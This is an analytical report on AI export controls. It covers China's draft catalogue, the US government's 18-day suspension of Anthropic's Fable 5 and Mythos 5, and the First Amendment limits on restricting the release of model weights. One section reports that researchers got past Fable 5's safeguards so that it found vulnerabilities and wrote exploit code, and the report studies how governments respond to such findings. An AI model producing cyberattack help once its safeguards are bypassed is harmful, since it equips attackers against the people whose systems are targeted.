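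On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the Catalog of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries include models, agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and methods for designing stacked chips.

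The press accounts describe several tests that could bring a model's weights under control:

- **Training data.** The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. The weights would presumably count as core technology, since they are what the model learned from the data.
- **Users.** It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.
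- **Cyber functions.** EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities.
- **Size or performance.** China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) says that exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain leading capabilities, could face restrictions. The article is a repost from Natural News, an unreliable American site, so this threshold is uncertain.

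A company would also need permission to deploy a model that contains restricted technology abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore serve a customer in Singapore from computers in Hangzhou without a licence, but might need one to put the same model on a server in Singapore.

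The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. AsiaOne reports that the draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If those exports need even a simplified licence, the exemption probably does not cover every new release. A developer might be free to keep distributing weights that are already public but need a licence to post a restricted model for the first time.

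Part of the scheme took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers in advance, as described in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. In the same week, the Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public. Publication evidently did not stop, but GLM-5.3 may not have met any of the draft's tests, so its release is little evidence of how the draft treats new models.

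The ministry describes the draft revision as routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It also says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that it wants to prevent misuse. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), a state media account, stresses national security and the protection of core technologies. Analysts quoted by Global Times say that China used to import most of its technology and now also exports a good deal.

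These aims can conflict. A ministry mainly concerned with preventing misuse would worry about any model weights that could help a criminal, valuable or not, while one mainly concerned with protecting Chinese industry would worry about the industry's most advanced designs, even harmless ones. The solar entries in the same draft suggest that commercial protection is at least part of the purpose.

### How the two designs compare

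Both governments focused on weights that were still private. Neither restricted hosted access, so a foreign user could send requests to a controlled model, and a foreign developer could try to distil it by training a copy on its outputs. The American rule at least counted the computation used to train the original model towards the copy's total. But it would not have covered a developer that used no controlled chips or American technology, because American law would not have applied.

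The American and Chinese rules differ mainly in how they identify a dangerous model. Developers could calculate the American threshold before training began, so they could tell in advance whether they would need a licence. But it measured the computation used in training, and a developer with better methods could have produced a more dangerous model below the threshold. The Chinese tests for cyber functions are more closely tied to the harm, but they are much harder to apply, because any strong general model can find software vulnerabilities and can probably write malicious code if someone removes its safeguards. If officials read those entries broadly, they would cover every leading Chinese model, while a narrow reading would cover only specialised tools and miss the general models that attackers are more likely to use.

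The reported Chinese threshold of 2 trillion parameters, if accurate, counts all the weights in the file, while the American rule counted the operations used to produce them. A model with 2 trillion weights that used 50 billion at a time, trained on 20 trillion fragments of text, would meet the Chinese threshold but reach only about 6 percent of the American one. A smaller model trained for much longer could fall under the American rule but not the Chinese one, even if it was more capable.

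The test based on training data has no counterpart in the American rule, 4E091. It seems to address a different risk, that someone abroad could extract national secrets from the weights. This makes it closer to classification than to a control on dangerous capabilities, because it depends on the model's training data rather than its abilities.

The two governments also introduced their rules in opposite ways. The Commerce Department wrote detailed conditions and gave companies four months to prepare, but a new administration abandoned the rule before the government had learned anything about actual transfers. China began with registration and left the final conditions for later. If companies comply, Chinese officials will know which listed technologies are leaving the country, and who is receiving them, before they finalize the catalogue. American agencies often lacked such a record when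 they tried to find out whether a control had worked.

Neither government has clearly settled how to treat the first publication of a very dangerous model. The American rule expressly exempted intentional publication, even of a model whose private sale the government would have refused. The Chinese draft may require permission for some first releases, though the ministry could tighten or drop that requirement in the final catalogue. If the ministry keeps and enforces it, China will control releases that the American rule exempted. That would also affect developers in other countries who build on Chinese open-weight models.

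## What happened when the deemed-export rule was applied to AI models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department never enforced its general rule on model weights, but in June 2026 it controlled two AI models by sending a letter to Anthropic, a leading American developer. Both models were hosted, so users never held the weights. Within hours of the letter, nobody outside the company could use either model. The controls lasted 18 days.

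### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

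At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched off both models for all users that night but kept its older ones online.

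After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because it had few users and officials could approve them by name. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

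### An instrument built for particular buyers

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence, without writing a general rule. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department doesn't publish it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about products bound for China. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce has regularly used these letters for chip exports to particular buyers. Egan called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

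The letter cited two legal grounds, as Thea Kendler and other lawyers explain in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

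Neither ground fits easily. The regulation allows immediate action, but only for a short list of countries, and the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. The statutory provision isn't limited to those countries, but it may require more procedure. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for such letters, S&P Global (2026) reported.

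### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, a university checks one researcher's citizenship before sharing a file. Anthropic had to apply the same test to a service that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to verify anyone's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an Indian engineer in Ohio uses the same network as an American colleague.

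Many requests also come from other companies' software. A sales platform or coding tool may call the model automatically for whoever is using it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. To comply selectively, the company would have needed each of those customers to check its own users and block some of them. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but a decision usually takes weeks. The order was already in force, so turning the models off was the only safe way to obey it.

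### Why did officials act?

The government and Anthropic agree that the letter followed a report of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

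David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side in a social media post. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for the assessment work.

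Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor flaws that were already known. After further testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic did not say in either statement whether officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 before the letter, which is the central claim in Sacks's account.

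Another reason may have been that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributed this claim to one unnamed person. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations. Such a suspicion would explain why the letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, but a simpler possible explanation is that officials wanted a power they could use immediately.

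Some critics suspected retaliation. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the letter. Sacks denied any connection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This is evidence that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

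### Was access an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least "facially plausible", and distinguished three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the answers and the use of the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stayed on the servers that ran the model, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who worked with them. Rozenshtein warned that this might bar some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. The second letter removed that problem by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

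The answers do reach users, and Rozenshtein argued that an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks could itself count as technology under the EAR's broad definition. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so this argument would support a duty to block certain answers. It could justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers. The letter didn't make this argument. It named the two models but, as Mayer Brown's lawyers note, did not identify any controlled item that the models might help someone develop or use.

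That leaves the use of the model, which is what nearly all of Anthropic's customers lost. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, explains why providing that use is hard to call an export. The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release", and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees neither its weights nor its code. The department had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies had relied on those opinions for years. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

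The department could reply that the 2009 opinion concerned a company that rented out computing power. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the opinion held that such a company is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced with that power. An AI developer is more closely involved in what the customer receives, because it supplies the system that generates the answer. The House bill is also weak evidence about existing law, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

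The Harvard essay predicts that the department will argue that access to a model amounts to a slow release of the model itself, because of distillation. Anthropic has itself complained of distillation by Chinese laboratories. The essay responds that a skilled engineer can often reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Distillation is a better argument for limiting customers who send huge numbers of requests than for cutting off everyone. Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

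In a broader objection quoted by the Cato Institute, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel had argued that export rules deal with "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while a model produces new answers on demand for people its provider may not know. The government's legal position was therefore strongest for a few foreign employees and weakest for the customers, who were almost everyone affected. A week after Legion sued, the department lifted the controls, ending most of what the company wanted a judge to undo.

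### Any dangerous capability, or only a new one?

The dispute over the bypass was partly about when a government should control a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two theories. Under the first, a model warrants control if it has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. Under the second, it warrants control only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing models allow. The 2024 study of marginal risk and the 2025 rule's exemption for some closed models were both based on the second theory.

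Controlling only new capabilities keeps controls rare and avoids hurting American companies for no gain when a determined attacker could use a substitute. But officials would need to know what every other leading model can do, and might get proof of a new danger too late. Controlling any sensitive capability, new or not, is easier to administer, and Hoefer thinks agencies will prefer it for that reason. But nearly every leading model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, so they could end up controlling all of them.

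Anthropic's defence relied on the second theory. If its tests were right, the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not get from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But those tests covered only what the reported bypass had produced. Fable 5 had the same model behind its safeguards as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who feared that someone would soon find a wider bypass would have compared that underlying model with its rivals.

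*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers measured a gap of this kind in July. Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts against recent browser flaws. The best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, averaged 20. So there was a case for restricting Mythos 5 even on the narrower theory. The case for restricting Fable 5 depended on how likely a wider bypass was, and the letter included no estimate of that.

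The main argument for acting early is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This argument is much weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can turn it off, as Anthropic did. Users then lose access to the model, though they keep the answers they already have and may have used them to train another model. The argument applies fully to weights that anyone can download, so a government could reasonably set a lower threshold for controlling the release of weights than for controlling hosted access.

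Officials had no published standard of either kind. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass on four points: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first point reflects the narrower theory, which suits companies that want fewer interventions. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know when it applied.

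### How much one letter achieved

Lutnick's letter worked within an evening, far faster than most earlier controls on knowledge, because a single company ran the service, obeyed the law and had a great deal to lose. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion.

The government also gained influence that outlasted the controls. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses and computing power for government tests. On 30 June, when the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have access to Mythos 5.

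The letter could also influence whether other developers joined a voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June, for showing models to the government up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if a company declined to take part, Kessler said that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the compulsory approval scheme that the order had disclaimed.

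Much of the harm was to people who were not suspected of anything. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses had to stop mid-task and allied governments lost access without warning. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Chris McGuire, interviewed in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still allowed China to get the chips used to make them. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the episode pushed customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can turn off. None of these accounts measures how many customers left, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so the lasting damage is uncertain.

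The security benefit is just as hard to measure. If other models could do everything the bypass had unlocked, attackers lost very little during the 18 days. But if someone could soon have found a more serious bypass, Anthropic gained time to improve its safeguards first.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

The letter worked because Anthropic could turn off the only service that needed controlling. Andrew Reddie writes in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that with such a service, access to a capability crosses a border while the weights stay where they are.

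If Anthropic had instead posted the weights on 9 June as a one-terabyte file, a single gigabit line could have sent out about 32 copies in the three days before the letter arrived. Each recipient could also have passed the file on. Anthropic could not have recalled those copies or updated them with the safeguard it trained in June.

Publishing the weights would also have changed the legal position. An "is informed" letter can cover only items subject to the EAR, and most published technology is not. To keep the weights from spreading, the department would have had to act before 9 June and stop Anthropic from publishing them.

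## Could the US government lawfully forbid the publication of weights?

A developer that posts weights for anyone to download is publishing them, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution makes publication much harder to restrict than a private sale. Congress could probably pass a law requiring a licence to release the weights of a few highly capable models. A ban based on existing law would be easier to challenge, and the government would struggle to suppress independent research papers on AI under any law. No court has ruled on weights, so these are predictions. The nearest cases concern a hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, DVDs and printable guns.

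### What courts ask

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing scheme that stops speech before it is published. Judges distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public may never find out what the government suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts accept licensing more readily than an outright ban if the law limits officials' discretion and a judge can promptly review a refusal.

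Courts also consider whether a rule targets the content of speech, because that determines which test applies, and the choice of test often decides the case. A ban on speeches about immigration is content-based, so it has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight is content-neutral, so it faces only intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest, restrict little more speech than necessary and leave people other ways to communicate. If a rule doesn't restrict speech at all, neither test applies.

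### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month. He found that the disputed passages met even the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

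The magazine appealed, but a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information before the appeals court ruled. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The decision therefore remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it.

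The *Progressive* decision still offers the government its best argument for stopping a publication that could cause a catastrophe. But Judge Warren could rely on a statute written for nuclear secrets, and nobody doubted how destructive a hydrogen bomb would be. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government could not show that AI was comparably destructive. Tests have since shown that leading models can write serious browser exploits, so the evidence is now stronger for cyberattacks. Even so, the damage from a release would depend on what other people later did with the weights, which makes it hard to call "direct" and "immediate".

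### From encryption to printable guns

Courts have disagreed for almost 30 years about when computer code counts as speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed the main rulings on behalf of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. The earliest came from the dispute over encryption exports.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or a paper describing it. He won in a trial court and then, in 1999, in the Ninth Circuit, by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. It expressed no opinion on object code, the form a machine executes.

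The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has no legal force, though other courts often cite it. He adds that people often reduce it to the slogan "code is speech", which goes well beyond what the judges decided.

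Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges applied only intermediate scrutiny, since code also makes machines do things. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. *Junger* is binding precedent in four states, including Ohio and Michigan.

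Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. The State Department let him export a printed book on cryptography but required a licence for a disk containing the book's source code. In 1996 a trial judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech and upheld the requirement as content-neutral. The appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, so *Karn* set no lasting precedent.

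*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government that wants to stop people posting a file. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program online that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the law was aimed at the program's ability to decrypt films, not at any idea it conveyed. The ruling binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

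Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. It sued the State Department for applying arms export rules to those files. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to let the company post them while the case continued. The majority didn't decide whether the files were speech, but reasoned that any files posted in the meantime would stay available permanently. An AI developer could likewise have to keep its weights private during years of litigation, even if it eventually won.

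The State Department settled in 2018. New Jersey's attorney general then threatened the company with legal action, and the state made it a crime to send such files to people there who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. The Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in February 2026. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". The court said that judges should distinguish the two by asking what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The company had not provided these details about its own files and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint.

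The court compared the problem to earlier cases in which judges had treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, even though the charts contain information. It also observed that laws against distributing ransomware don't violate the Constitution just because ransomware is code. But it did not decide that gun files are never speech.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The next month the justices told New Jersey to respond, which doesn't mean they will take the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). For now the Third Circuit's test binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania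 and Delaware, and developers' chances depend partly on where their case is heard.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks that the First Amendment mostly does not protect weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other, but people distribute weights so that computers can run them. Even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from reading a model's billions of numbers. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion, comparing weights to object code. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss.

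Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the strongest case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights are data processed by a separate algorithm, and that a language model's weights encode a vast collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling.

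Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD without a machine either, but that does not allow the government to ban the recording. However, a CD player reproduces the song that a musician recorded, while a model produces new text that its developer never chose or saw, which weakens the comparison. Paradis acknowledges that models abstract their data much more than ordinary compression does, but sees no basis in existing law for treating this difference as decisive.

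His argument also covers only language models and leaves out some of the models that worry governments most. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data gets, so a specialised biology model would have a weaker claim to protection than a chatbot.

Another argument is that releasing weights is part of scientific communication. Rozenshtein describes a 2024 submission to the government, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". When researchers release a model's weights with a paper, others can check the results and study how the model works. They can't do that with the paper alone, especially if repeating the training would cost millions of dollars.

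Rozenshtein's reply relies on an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't turn the padlock into speech. If it did, every object would be speech about itself. This is a good answer to the claim that all weights are protected. It is less convincing when a university team releases a small model so that specialists can examine particular weights, because the weights are then the subject of a discussion between researchers.

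Under the Third Circuit's test, that team would have a reasonable claim, but a company that releases a model for general use would have a weak one. *Corley* would help both get intermediate scrutiny, but nothing stricter. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is sceptical of such claims but concedes that weights can have a First Amendment dimension. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. That is sensible, because a scheme designed on the assumption that weights are not speech could fail if one appeals court disagreed.

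### Papers, weights and hosted models

The government could restrict papers about a model, the release of its weights, or access to a hosted version. Courts would probably treat these three restrictions differently.

| Restriction | Free-speech claim | Likely test | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a research paper | Strong | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | None that clearly covers private AI research |
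| Licensing the release of weights | Uncertain, better for research releases | Licensing safeguards plus intermediate or strict scrutiny; neither if weights are not speech | Export law, in part |
| Restricting a hosted model | Fairly strong for users | Probably intermediate scrutiny, but strict if the rule targets particular ideas | Disputed |

A scientific paper explains ideas to other people, so it is almost certainly speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of independent AI research as a classic prior restraint. Officials would have to persuade a judge that publishing the particular paper would do immediate and irreparable damage. Classifying it wouldn't be enough, because the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the government lost that case. Showing such damage would be especially hard for a paper on training methods, since a reader would still need chips,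 data and months of work to use it.

Licensing the release of weights is easier to defend. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment is hardly an obstacle. If they are, much depends on which models need a licence. A rule based on the amount of computing used in training appears content-neutral, because it applies regardless of what the model can say. A rule based on whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the substance of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The computing rule is therefore legally safer, but computing is a poor measure of danger. The government might instead base the rule on tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, and rely on *Corley* to argue that the rule is aimed at a function.

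Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing weights might survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from giving legal training to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. They argue that published weights would similarly give dangerous groups resources they lack. But the training in *Holder* went directly to those groups, and the Court distinguished it from independent speech. A developer who posts weights for everyone isn't working with terrorists, so the precedent supports a ban less than Mark and Scher suggest.

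Restricting a hosted model affects more people's speech, because users lose a tool for writing and finding information. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers and that developers make protected editorial choices when they train it. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that the answers are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But he accepts that courts should give weaker protection to tools that help people speak, as they do for loudspeakers.

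The First Amendment may therefore protect access to a hosted model better than the release of weights, and a release is much harder to undo. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was open to a First Amendment objection as well as to the doubts about export law. A licence requirement for weights would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if the hosted model stayed available. Rozenshtein notes that most people who use AI never need the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings do need them, so a careful law would give these researchers controlled access.

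### What the statutes allow

A restriction that the Constitution permits still needs a basis in statute. The Commerce Department could add an exception for weights to the published exclusion, so the exclusion is not a serious obstacle by itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the department's export decisions from the usual rule-making procedure and from the ordinary form of court review. The exemption from court review lets officials act quickly but makes a licensing scheme more vulnerable under the First Amendment.

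The Act covers exports, including deemed exports. Posting a file where foreigners can download it can reasonably be called an export, and officials took this view of encryption software in the 1990s. But the Act doesn't regulate what Americans give one another, so a complete ban on publication would go further than a control on exports. A developer could ask to distribute weights only to people verified to be inside the United States and not foreign persons, much as Defense Distributed now screens out visitors from abroad. This would do little to contain the weights, since any recipient could leak them.

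The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many foreign transactions, but Congress exempted "information or informational materials" in 1988. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The 2018 export law has the same exemption, so a developer could also invoke it against the Commerce Department.

The government would reply that weights are a working product, not information like a film or a book. It could also point to an exception for certain national security export controls. However, that exception refers to sections of a 1979 law that Congress has since repealed, so both sides could argue over its effect. The Treasury Department reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist. On that reading, a finished file of weights could qualify more easily than answers that a hosted model has not yet generated.

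The major questions doctrine is a further limit. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that it would apply to a general licensing scheme for AI, a field that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict the release of open weights.

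That conclusion may be too strong for exports, because the 2018 Act expressly mentions emerging technology, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. A licence requirement for sending weights to a foreign company would probably survive a court challenge, but a rule that used the same Act to stop Americans from publishing weights to each other would be much more vulnerable.

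The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, is less suited to forbidding publication. Mark and Scher point out that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and that weights are hardly scarce, since anyone can copy them.

### Safeguards, and the Senate draft

A new statute could solve the problem of authority, but a court that regarded weights as speech would still examine how the licensing worked. Mark and Scher take four safeguards from earlier cases:

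1. **Clear standards.** The law should say which models need a licence and what test results justify a refusal. "Contrary to national security" would leave officials too much discretion.
2. **A prompt decision.** Officials should have a fixed deadline, after which the developer may publish unless a judge orders otherwise. A month for testing is much easier to defend than an indefinite hold.
3. **Court review.** A developer should be able to challenge a refusal quickly, with a procedure for secret evidence.
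4. **The burden of proof on the government.** Officials should have to show what the weights would add to models that people can already download.

Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit largely because the encryption rules lacked several of these safeguards, though the court later withdrew its opinion. Mark and Scher note that courts do not require the safeguards for a truly content-neutral rule, but Congress would be unwise to rely on that exception. Requirements for deadlines and evidence would make the scheme slower and more expensive to run, and AI capabilities may change faster than an agency can revise its standards.

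The federal government's current arrangements fall short of the first safeguard. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration has not published its framework for advanced models and that it is unclear which models the framework covers. A developer cannot comply with a standard it hasn't seen, and a judge would have difficulty reviewing a decision based on an unpublished standard. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues more generally that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.

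John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has held talks with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on an AI bill, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

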